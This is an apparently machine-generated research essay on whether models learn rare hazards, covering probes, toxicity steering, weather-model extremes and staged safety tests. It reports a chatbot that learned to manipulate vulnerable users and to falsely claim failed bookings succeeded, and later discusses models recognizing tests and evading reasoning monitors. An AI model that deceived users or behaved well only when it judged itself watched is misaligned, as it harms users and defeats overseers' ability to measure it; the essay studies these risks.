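The clearest test would keep the model and the hazard the same and vary only the amount of ordinary text. Suppose a model with 410 million parameters sees a new hazard 250 times. By the estimate above, the hazard is common enough to be worth storing only if the training data total less than about 100 billion tokens. If only the number of examples matters, the model should learn the hazard equally well from 10 billion tokens and from a trillion. If share matters too, it should fail with a trillion, where the hazard would be about ten times too rare. Souly and colleagues trained their 600-million-parameter models on at most 24 billion tokens, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

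A model that fails with a trillion tokens may also have learned the hazard and then forgotten it between appearances. To check, the researchers would have to test the model right after the hazard appears as well as at the end of training. They could also train a model on 10,000 appearances in a trillion tokens, which should succeed if the hazard's small share of the data caused the failure.

Researchers could test whether a model learns a hazard as one pattern or many by training one model on 100,000 descriptions of a single hazard and another on one description each of 100,000 unrelated hazards. If the first model recognizes new descriptions after seeing each training description far fewer times than the second model needs, it is treating the hazard as one pattern. Repeating the tests with the Adam and Muon optimizers would show whether the optimizer changes the threshold or only how quickly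 a model crosses it.

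## Are rare concepts missing from the model, or present but unused?

A chatbot that fails to warn about carbon monoxide may have no internal representation of the danger, or it may have one that doesn't influence its reply. If the representation is missing, the developer needs more examples in pretraining. If it is present, a smaller change may be enough, such as retraining the last layer, rewarding the right response or letting the model reason for longer. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have used "concept" to mean single facts, rare words, and broad categories such as toxicity.

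### How far one concept overlaps with others

Because of superposition, a probe may find a concept that is still hard to separate from its neighbors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed a measure of this overlap. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, and its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature's direction:

entanglement of feature i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

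A value of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them. Opposite directions also count as fully entangled, because strengthening one feature weakens the other.

When three features share two dimensions, spreading their directions evenly gives each feature an entanglement of 0.5. Making one direction perpendicular to the other two reduces that feature's entanglement to 0, but the other two then lie on the same line and have an entanglement of 1. Making one hazard easier to separate can therefore make other concepts harder to tell apart.

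Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so the network had only four dimensions to store 12 features. The researchers then varied how much data came from one source. When that source was scarce, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its data increased, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8. Changing the amount of data was enough to produce this effect, whereas researchers had set each feature's importance by hand in the earlier toy models of superposition.

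### Models trained on toxic text

Li and colleagues then looked for the same effect in language models with about a billion parameters, using toxicity as the scarce concept. They trained the models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which is web text filtered to remove toxic material, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% and kept the amount of clean text the same.

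Researchers trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words, to recognize statements that people had labeled as toxic. Adding 25% 4chan text to the training data raised the probes' average accuracy by only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, although it also produced more heads whose probes were highly accurate. Probes could already detect toxicity in the model trained on clean text, so the extra data improved an existing representation.

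The effect on control was much larger. *Steering* shifts a model's internal activity along a chosen direction while the model writes. Li and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity at three strengths. The table gives the toxicity of the models' text, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages their general ability.

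| Steering | Toxicity, clean text only | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 2.60 | 50 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36 | 2.63 | 16 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28 | 2.72 | 8 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 20 | 2.88 | 3 | 3.23 |

Weak steering made the model trained with 4chan data less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did far less damage. Above 10% 4chan text, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. Training on human-style preferences between answers showed a similar pattern, with toxicity of 39 for the clean model, 27 with 10% 4chan text and 29 with 20%. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, adding 4chan data lowered toxicity by less than two points.

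Li and colleagues attribute the better control to lower entanglement, but they measured entanglement only in the tiny transformer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that, across six models and 38 datasets, steering worked better when examples with and without a concept were further apart in the model's activity, relative to the spread within each group (a correlation of 0.76). In artificial data where the concept's true direction was known, this separation closely tracked how accurately the direction could be estimated from the examples, but had almost no relation to how much the features' directions overlapped. The 4chan text may therefore have improved control by making toxicity's direction easier to find, without moving it away from the directions of other concepts.

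For emergencies, the amount of added data is a bigger problem. A tenth of the training data is a thousand times the share of an emergency that makes up one conversation in 10,000. The experiment also covers only one concept in small models, and the models with more 4chan text had more training text overall. It supports giving a scarce concept more data but provides little evidence about how much is enough.

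### Facts without a simple representation

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how often a model has to see facts before it represents them in a simple form. They studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument, and approximated the model's step from one to the other with a linear formula:

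answer ≈ W × subject + b

The formula uses the same W and b for every musician. To test whether it describes how the model actually uses its representation of the subject, the researchers edited that representation with the formula. A successful edit would, for example, make the model write that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average once the two halves of a relation's facts had appeared together often enough in training. The threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances per fact in a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 in one with 6 billion and 4,000 in one with 1 billion. Reaching the threshold early or late in training made no difference.

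A model can know rare facts without storing them in the form that linear probes and steering depend on. The evidence comes from one rare relation, between stars and their constellations. Its pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits succeeded just 44% of the time, yet the 7-billion-parameter model named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

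### Facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall by testing behavior. They gave 13 models the Wikipedia text leading up to each of 2,150 facts, and counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply it more often than not. They also asked four questions about each fact without the surrounding text, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model could answer all four.

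For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, they compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most-visited fifth.

| | Rarely visited pages | Popular pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Out of every 100 rare facts, the model therefore lacked five or six and stored another 35 that it couldn't recall. About six in seven of its errors on rare facts were failures of recall. Letting it reason before answering raised its recall of stored rare facts by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for popular ones.

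Small models more often fail because they never stored the knowledge. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, failed to store 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters but only 23% at 27 billion. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models can learn rarer facts. A small classifier that screens messages for danger may therefore lack the concept of a rare hazard, while a large chatbot is more likely to have it but not use it.

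Models were also worse at recalling a fact in the opposite order from the source text. OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice questions, which show the answer among the options, most models did at least as well in the reverse direction.

Recognizing an emergency often requires this harder kind of recall. A medical article names carbon monoxide and then lists the symptoms, whereas a user describes the symptoms without knowing that gas is involved. A model could complete the article's list of symptoms and still fail to recognize carbon monoxide poisoning from the user's description.

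The gap for emergencies could be wider than the one Calderon and colleagues measured. They asked directly for the missing fact, but a person with a headache may ask only which painkiller to take. They also tested facts from Wikipedia, which are fairly prominent, so hazards that appear only in specialist sources could be missing from the model more often.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

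*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that models represent danger in general. The researchers trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model from Meta, to recognize conversations in which a bad response could cause significant harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, but its early attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers had it invent situations before writing messages in varied styles and languages.

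The best probes had an average AUROC above 91% on six other datasets, which included medical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and requests to AI systems that can use tools. They performed about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and needed roughly a millionth of the computation. The probes could therefore detect danger from the model's activations, even in settings unlike their training data.

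The probes were worse at distinguishing danger from things that resemble it. One probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency." It could also miss a request for "responsible money laundering," and it gave lower scores to harmful requests when they followed a harmless one about visiting Barcelona.

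In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained activation probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instructions. The estimated number of examples needed for half of the possible improvement had a median of 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

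When the training and test examples came from the same kind of conversation, instruction-following was no harder to learn than the other two concepts. All three needed only about 7 to 11 examples. The concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the others.

| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, synthetic conversations | AUROC on other kinds, existing datasets |
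|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 98% | 87% |
| Harmful replies | 86% | 75% |
| Instruction-following | 80% | 59% |

A probe trained to recognize high stakes in one setting could mostly recognize them in another, so the model seems to represent high stakes similarly across settings. This could help detect unfamiliar emergencies. But the high-stakes test covered only four kinds of conversation, two of them medical, so the probe may transfer less well across more varied dangers.

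A general representation of danger also doesn't guarantee that a model recognizes each particular danger, such as the headache that goes away outdoors. These tests would tend to miss such failures, because GPT-4o labeled the conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones. If GPT-4o overlooked a hazard, the conversation would be labeled low-stakes or discarded. The researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with the labels, but they could have missed subtle hazards too.

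### Rare names and rare words

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that concepts with more common names did not need less capable models. The study used 1,270 criteria for judging text, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labeled texts according to a criterion, and another had to work out the criterion from the labels. The researchers estimated how capable the models had to be for this to work, and compared the result with how often the words in the criterion's name appeared in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas a clear relationship would be expected if models learned concepts simply through frequent exposure.

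This is weak evidence about emergencies. The words in these names typically appeared around a million times each, so most of the criteria were not rare in the relevant sense. The frequency of a name is also a poor measure of exposure to a concept. "Active" and "voice" are common words, but most texts that contain them don't explain the active voice. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) points out the reverse problem, that texts can convey the same knowledge in many wordings, which a count of names would miss.

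Rare words allow a cleaner test because they are easy to count. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested whether models assign a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "this reformist" and the incorrect "these reformist". Replacing common nouns, verbs and adjectives with very rare ones, which occur about once in 6 million to 60 million words, lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points in seven models. The models could still distinguish correct from incorrect grammar when the words had seldom appeared in their training data.

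Accuracy fell more when the answer depended on knowledge of the rare word itself. To see that someone can be "lugged" but not "lolled" by another person, a model has to know that "loll" doesn't take an object. Rare hazards may also differ in whether they require specific knowledge. A model can apply a general rule about electricity and water to an appliance it has seldom read about, but it can't work out from a general rule that a particular rare plant is poisonous.

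A good probe score doesn't show how training produced a representation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed 12 concepts through the pretraining of two small models and measured how sensitive the loss was to the directions that represented each one. This sensitivity usually first peaked before or during the period when probe accuracy rose fastest. For some concepts it stayed high or rose again later, which suggests that they may need continual reinforcement, and a hazard that appears only a few times in training would get little of it.

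### Chatbots that learned to target vulnerable users

A model can learn to act on a rare feature of a conversation if its reward depends on that feature. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small chat model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging these temptations, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

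After training, the model encouraged the vulnerable users and gave the others appropriate advice. When the researchers changed the description of the user's character and kept the rest of the conversation nearly identical, the reply changed too. So the model was using information about the user, although the researchers didn't look for the internal pattern that represented it.

Llama had presumably learned about gullible people from its pretraining text, so the new training mainly had to connect that knowledge to its replies. This is consistent with rare concepts often being present but unused. It also suggests a developer could reward a model for recognizing people in danger and responding well. But 2% is 200 times as common as one in 10,000, and a reward can't reinforce a correct response to an emergency that never comes up in training.

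The harmful behavior was hard to detect and remove. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently on standard tests of flattery and toxicity than it had before training. Adding conventional safety data improved some of the test scores but did little to stop the behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

Filtering out conversations that another AI model judged harmful worked better in some settings but had side effects. A travel-booking chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. McKenzie and colleagues see a related risk in probes, because a probe that detects vulnerable users could help someone manipulate them as well as protect them.

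### When one case in 10,000 is real

Suppose a probe catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations. Let b be the base rate, c the share of emergencies it catches and f the share of ordinary conversations it flags. Then:

share of alarms that are real = c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

If half the conversations in a test are emergencies, 99% of the probe's alarms are real, but if one conversation in 10,000 is an emergency, only 0.94% are. The probe is equally good in both cases and has the same AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common emergencies are.

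For most alarms to signal real emergencies, the developer has to reduce false alarms about a hundredfold. The table shows what would happen in a million conversations if the probe could do this and still catch 95% of emergencies.

| Ordinary conversations flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
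| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

A stricter cutoff also misses more emergencies. Despite its high AUROC, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when set to flag 1% of other conversations. Their definition of high-stakes includes ordinary requests for medical or investment advice, so such conversations are probably much more common than one in 10,000. If they made up 5% of conversations, about 69% of the probe's alarms would be real. If a probe performed equally well on a danger that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

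Alarms from the probe in the table's first row can still be useful. The chance of an emergency after an alarm is 0.94%, far above the earlier threshold of 0.02% for a response whose false alarms do little harm. It is just below the 0.99% threshold for a response whose false alarms do 50 times as much harm.

A second classifier that uses more compute can check the probe's alarms. If it also caught 95% of emergencies and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would leave 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. Two classifiers that both react to the word "emergency" would do worse. McKenzie and colleagues found that combining a probe with a language model often beat either one alone, which suggests that their mistakes differ somewhat.

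Their way of combining the two would need to change for rare emergencies, however. It sends the larger model the conversations with scores closest to the median. This makes sense when half of the conversations are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary ones. When one in 10,000 is an emergency, the median conversation is ordinary, so the developer would have to send those with the highest scores instead.

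The six test datasets also contained only about 3,200 low-stakes conversations. A probe that wrongly flags 0.01% of conversations would probably flag none of them, and so would a probe with a tenth of that error rate. Measuring such low rates takes at least tens of thousands of ordinary conversations. Many of these should resemble emergencies, because an average over easy cases can hide a model's failure to distinguish a rare danger from its closest look-alikes.

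### Telling a missing concept from an unused one

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model had the concept, because the probe also learns from its own training examples. Given hundreds of messages about carbon monoxide, the probe could combine general features, such as headaches, being indoors and several people falling ill, into a detector that the model never had. To check for this, researchers could train the same probe on a model that has never read about the hazard.

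Researchers could test whether a rare concept is missing or present but unused by inventing a hazard and pretraining otherwise identical models on 0, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents about it. They would then train a probe to detect the hazard in each model's activity, and test it on new descriptions of the hazard mixed with harmless messages that use the same words. They would also strengthen the hazard's pattern in each model's activity and see whether the model's replies improved.

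| Probe does better than on the model with no documents | Strengthening the pattern improves replies | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No pattern to strengthen | The concept is missing |
| Yes | Yes | The concept is present but has too little influence |
| Yes | No | The information is present in a form that the model doesn't use |

If the concept is missing, developers could learn how many documents they need from the number at which the probe starts to improve. Because of cases like the constellations, when a probe fails, the researchers should also check that the model can't complete a sentence about the hazard.

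A simpler test works on existing chatbots. A researcher asks the model to complete a textbook sentence about a real but rare hazard, then sends it a message from someone who describes the symptoms without naming the cause. If the model completes the sentence correctly but misses the danger in the message, it has stored the fact but didn't use it. The researcher can then resend the message and ask the model to consider causes in the person's surroundings. If this produces a warning, the developer probably doesn't need more documents about the hazard.

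## Does training on mild or simulated cases carry over to severe real ones?

Developers usually have many mild cases of a danger and few severe ones. A chatbot's training data may contain thousands of conversations about someone who took one painkiller too many, and hardly any about a fatal dose. Developers can't easily test whether the mild cases prepare a model for the severe ones, because they would have to find and remove every mention of a severe case from web text. This is easier with weather models, which learn from a few decades of well-documented weather. Researchers can delete the severe storms, retrain the model and test how well it still predicts them.

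### Deleting the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. FourCastNet predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and feeding each prediction back in extends the forecast to several days. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

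The researchers measured the strength of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, by the air pressure at the center, in hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. They deleted every moment from the training data when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-category scale. Because this also removed a quarter of the data, they trained control models on data that lacked a random quarter but kept all the strong storms. They also made two other training sets, one without strong storms in the Western Pacific and one without strong storms in the North Atlantic, keeping those in other regions.

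The researchers trained five models on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Strong storms kept | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed | All | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | None | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed in the Western Pacific | About half | All storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
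| Strong storms removed in the North Atlantic | About nine-tenths | All storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The models trained without strong storms could follow a growing cyclone for about a day. Once the real cyclone's pressure approached 988 hPa, the cyclone in their forecasts nearly stopped intensifying. When the forecast started with a storm already stronger than that, they predicted it would weaken.

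Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, shows the size of the error. Nearly all pressure forecasts from the models trained on strong storms fell below 970 hPa, the researchers' threshold for Category 5, although about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without them stayed above 980 hPa for five days. The pressure in ERA5 was 960 hPa, according to a later account by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, so these forecasts were at least 20 hPa too high, with no indication of the error.

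Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 cyclones, and the paths of Category 5 storms. Severe storms, like emergencies, are too rare to affect average scores much.

The deletion removed Category 3 and 4 storms as well as Category 5, so the models had to extrapolate a long way, from 988 hPa to below 970. A model trained on Category 4 storms might be able to forecast slightly stronger ones. Sun and colleagues also tested only one kind of model and one kind of extreme weather, because training each of the 25 models took about a week on four powerful chips. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, since these models learn in much the same way, but other kinds of extreme weather may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

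### Stronger than anything seen, or seen somewhere else

A severe case can be new to a model in two ways. It may be more severe than anything in the training data, so the model has to *extrapolate*. Or the training data may contain equally severe cases only in other settings, so the model has to *transfer* what it learned from them. FourCastNet failed at extrapolation but partly succeeded at transfer. Models trained without strong Western Pacific storms could still forecast them, and did about as well as the fully trained models on three of 13. Their training data contained only about half as many strong storms in total, which may explain why they did worse on the other ten.

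Transfer worked only between storms that develop in the same way. Low pressure was common in all the training data, because winter storms outside the tropics often go well below 988 hPa. But seeing low pressure in those storms didn't help with tropical cyclones. Temperature differences between air masses drive the winter storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. Very low pressure is also much more closely linked to very strong wind in the tropics than elsewhere.

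The distinction between transfer and extrapolation also matters for other hazards because it determines which data a developer should look for. Suppose a chatbot's training data includes severe overdoses in English conversations but only mild ones in Portuguese. To handle a severe overdose in Portuguese, it has to transfer what it learned in English, and more English examples might help. If the data includes only mild overdoses in any language, the chatbot has to extrapolate, and thousands more mild examples may not help at all. FourCastNet was trained on every Category 1 and 2 storm in 37 years of data, and that was not enough for it to extrapolate to much stronger ones.

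Severe cases also often differ from mild ones in kind. Someone who has taken a dangerous amount of paracetamol may feel well on the first day while liver damage is developing. A model that has learned from mild cases that feeling well is a good sign would wrongly conclude that this person is safe.

A study of a real storm found the same pattern. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in the training data of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast forecast the rainfall eight days ahead. They attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data and found no evidence that the model had extrapolated from weaker ones. The evidence for transfer is weaker than in the hurricane experiment because the researchers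 did not retrain GraphCast without those similar storms.

It might seem that a model succeeds at severe cases by learning the laws behind them, which would then also hold for unseen cases. FourCastNet offers some evidence against this. In a cyclone, away from the surface, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the forces on the rotating air:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = V²/r + f × V

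Here g is gravity, V is the wind speed around the center, r is the distance from the center and f depends on the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The storms in the training data obey this law. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the two sides of the equation didn't match within about 200 kilometers of the center, even when the model was trained on every strong storm. It could forecast how a severe cyclone would develop without learning this basic law. Forcing a model to obey the law might therefore not help it with unseen storms.

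### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking local weather provides a much larger test than 20 cyclones. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) compared several AI models with HRES, the European weather center ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Physics World reported that the data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. HRES had smaller errors on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast length. This looked like strong evidence that AI models can't go beyond their training data.

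Later work gives another explanation. Most of these AI models predict a single number and are trained to minimize squared error, which leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of 41°C and a 70% chance of 35°C, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 36.8°C. If the record is 40°C, the model won't forecast a record, even if it has learned the correct probabilities. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes forecasts 41°C.

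Scoring forecasts only on days when a record occurred ignores false alarms, which favors HRES. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both missed records and false alarms. Zhang also led the original comparison. The paper's rates for heat records in 2022 work out as follows for every 100 records that occurred.

| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
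|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES missed 26 fewer records than Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, but raised 88 more false alarms. By these counts, HRES does less harm if a missed record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. For a dangerous heat wave, the ratio seems likely to be well above that.

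But a forecaster could also lower the temperature at which Aurora's forecast triggers a warning, just as a developer can lower the threshold for treating a message as an emergency. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts were about equally informative about records and differed mainly in how well their numbers matched the outcomes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected for such mismatches before scoring the forecasts and found that AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative in most settings, including at thresholds for records. Much of the problem was therefore in what earlier sections call the readout.

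Newer AI systems avoid the averaging by producing many possible outcomes instead of one. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two such systems with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. They found that 39–45% of heat records were hotter than all the physics-based forecasts, while 9–21% were hotter than all the AI forecasts. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI systems still did better on scores that also count false alarms. The advantage was smaller at weather stations, where the AI systems missed 50–52% of records entirely and the physics-based forecasts missed 62–63%. *Beyond the record* (2026) also evaluates AI systems that give probabilities, and disputes that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

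These results don't contradict the hurricane experiment, because a record in these studies is a record for one place and one month. A temperature of 38°C may be unprecedented in London in July but ordinary in Madrid. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that an event can be unprecedented where it happens but still have precedents in a global model's training data. Forecasting many of these records may therefore have required only transfer. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and they leave open whether AI can forecast cyclones and extreme rainfall beyond the historical record.

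### Making a severe storm is different from forecasting one

If the data lacks severe cases, a developer can try to generate them. Generating a severe case is easier than forecasting one, because the developer decides in advance that the case will be severe. A good generator can show what the early signs of a severe case look like, but not how common severe cases are or how often the same signs come before something harmless. A forecaster needs to know both of these as well, for the same reason that even a good probe raises mostly false alarms when emergencies are rare.

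Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for severe storms much as an adversary searches for a model's failures. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looked for small changes to the initial weather conditions that would turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. They used gradient descent through a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections, minimizing the difference between the forecast and a target of extremely low pressure near where Sandy came ashore, plus a penalty for large changes to the initial conditions.

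The altered Fiona turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy. Altering four other hurricanes also produced storms stronger than Sandy. But when Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of about the same size to Fiona's initial weather, none produced a similar storm. The search shows that such a storm may be possible, but not how likely it is. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane.

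In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran 400 simulations of a summer in a simple physics-based climate model. At intervals, an AI model forecast which simulations were heading toward a heat wave. The program copied those, stopped some of the others, and adjusted the weight of each to account for these changes when estimating probabilities. This is a form of importance sampling.

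This gave accurate estimates for heat waves as rare as one in 50,000 years, with up to about 100 times less computation than ordinary simulation. When the researchers used the AI model alone to simulate 50,000 summers, it got the frequency of heat waves wrong, even for those that occur every decade or so. Its forecasts were good enough to pick out promising simulations, but simulating the extremes still required the physical equations.

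The best evidence that a learned model can go beyond its data comes from StormGen, a rainfall generator that completes a storm from its first hours of rain. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) removed the 96 periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, from a decade of Texas data. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical storm, 34% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak, and this share did not systematically fall for the most severe storms.

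StormGen succeeded where FourCastNet failed, but it had an easier task. The researchers set StormGen to generate an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict that one was coming. StormGen's researchers also excluded storms from training by the combination of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included some storms about as long as the excluded ones and others about as intense. If so, StormGen had to combine two extremes already in its training data, like the networks that added up rare digits they had memorized separately.

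The model's storms were also too wet. Starting from one hour of Harvey's rain, it produced a median of 268 millimeters over the next 24 hours in two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues therefore recommend its storms for testing flood defenses, but say their frequency and size need correcting before anyone uses them to estimate risk.

Several of these researchers suggest adding generated extremes to the training data of AI forecasters, and a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists this among the remedies for the problem with records. None of the three generation studies tried it. The natural test would be to add Category 5 storms from a physics-based simulation to the training data of the FourCastNet models that had seen no strong storms, and check how much of the lost skill returns. Sun and colleagues consider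 such simulated storms more promising than storms from a generative AI model, which may not produce realistic extremes beyond its own training data.

### Severe cases that can only be staged

Developers can't give an AI system a real chance to cause irreversible harm to see what it would do. They have to stage every such example in training and testing, and the model may detect that the situation isn't real.

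If a model can recognize every staged example, adding more of them can't ensure that it learns to behave well in general rather than just when a situation looks staged. Either behavior would produce the same answers throughout training, so training doesn't favor the first.

Staging also distorts the measurements. Let m be the share of cases in which a model misbehaves when it thinks they are real, and q the share of staged cases it recognizes. If it always behaves well in the cases it recognizes, then:

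measured misconduct = (1 − q) × m

If m is 20% and q is 50%, tests would show misconduct in 10% of cases. If further training raised q to 95% but left m unchanged, measured misconduct would fall to 1% and the model would be no safer. Training on near-copies of a test, as Anthropic did with its honeypots, could have this effect.

Models do seem to recognize tests more often. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognized it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Features for fake or suspicious content also became more prominent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its training. These findings make recognition a practical concern, but a model that recognizes a test may not behave differently because of it. Researchers can check by weakening the internal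 pattern that marks a situation as staged and seeing whether misconduct increases.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it has encountered dramatic opportunities for harm only in tests, it may assume a real one is another test and do something irreversible because it expects no consequences.

### How far hurricanes resemble emergencies

The hurricane experiment is most relevant to models that learn from one narrow kind of data, such as a small classifier trained only on labeled messages. If all its examples of self-harm are mild, good accuracy on new mild examples is weak evidence that it will recognize severe ones. A developer can check this as Sun and colleagues did, by removing the most severe cases from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on the removed cases.

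A large language model has usually read about severe cases, such as fatal overdoses in medical textbooks and ruinous frauds in court reports. This makes it more like the FourCastNet models that had seen strong storms in another ocean. But it still has to apply a textbook's description to a message from somebody who doesn't know what is wrong, and models' difficulty recalling facts in reverse suggests that this can fail. The results from Anthropic's advice data are more hopeful, because training on other people's dilemmas improved the model's conduct in its own. Tice and colleagues' fictional stories, most of them set in milder situations, helped much less than documents about high-stakes choices, though the experiment couldn't separate the possible reasons.

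Simulation is also more trustworthy for weather. The equations for air and heat still hold in a storm stronger than any on record, so a physics-based model can produce a severe case no one has observed. Driving simulators share part of this advantage, because physics determines how a car brakes but not how another driver reacts. No comparable equations describe a person in crisis or a con artist. A language model that writes such cases draws on its own training data and may leave out the same unusual ones the developer lacks.

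A hurricane also doesn't change its path because a model has learned to forecast it, whereas a manipulator looks for whatever the training left out. Forecasters find out within days whether they were right about a storm, and can add it to the training data for the next one. After an AI system takes an irreversible action, its developer may not get another chance to use what they learned.
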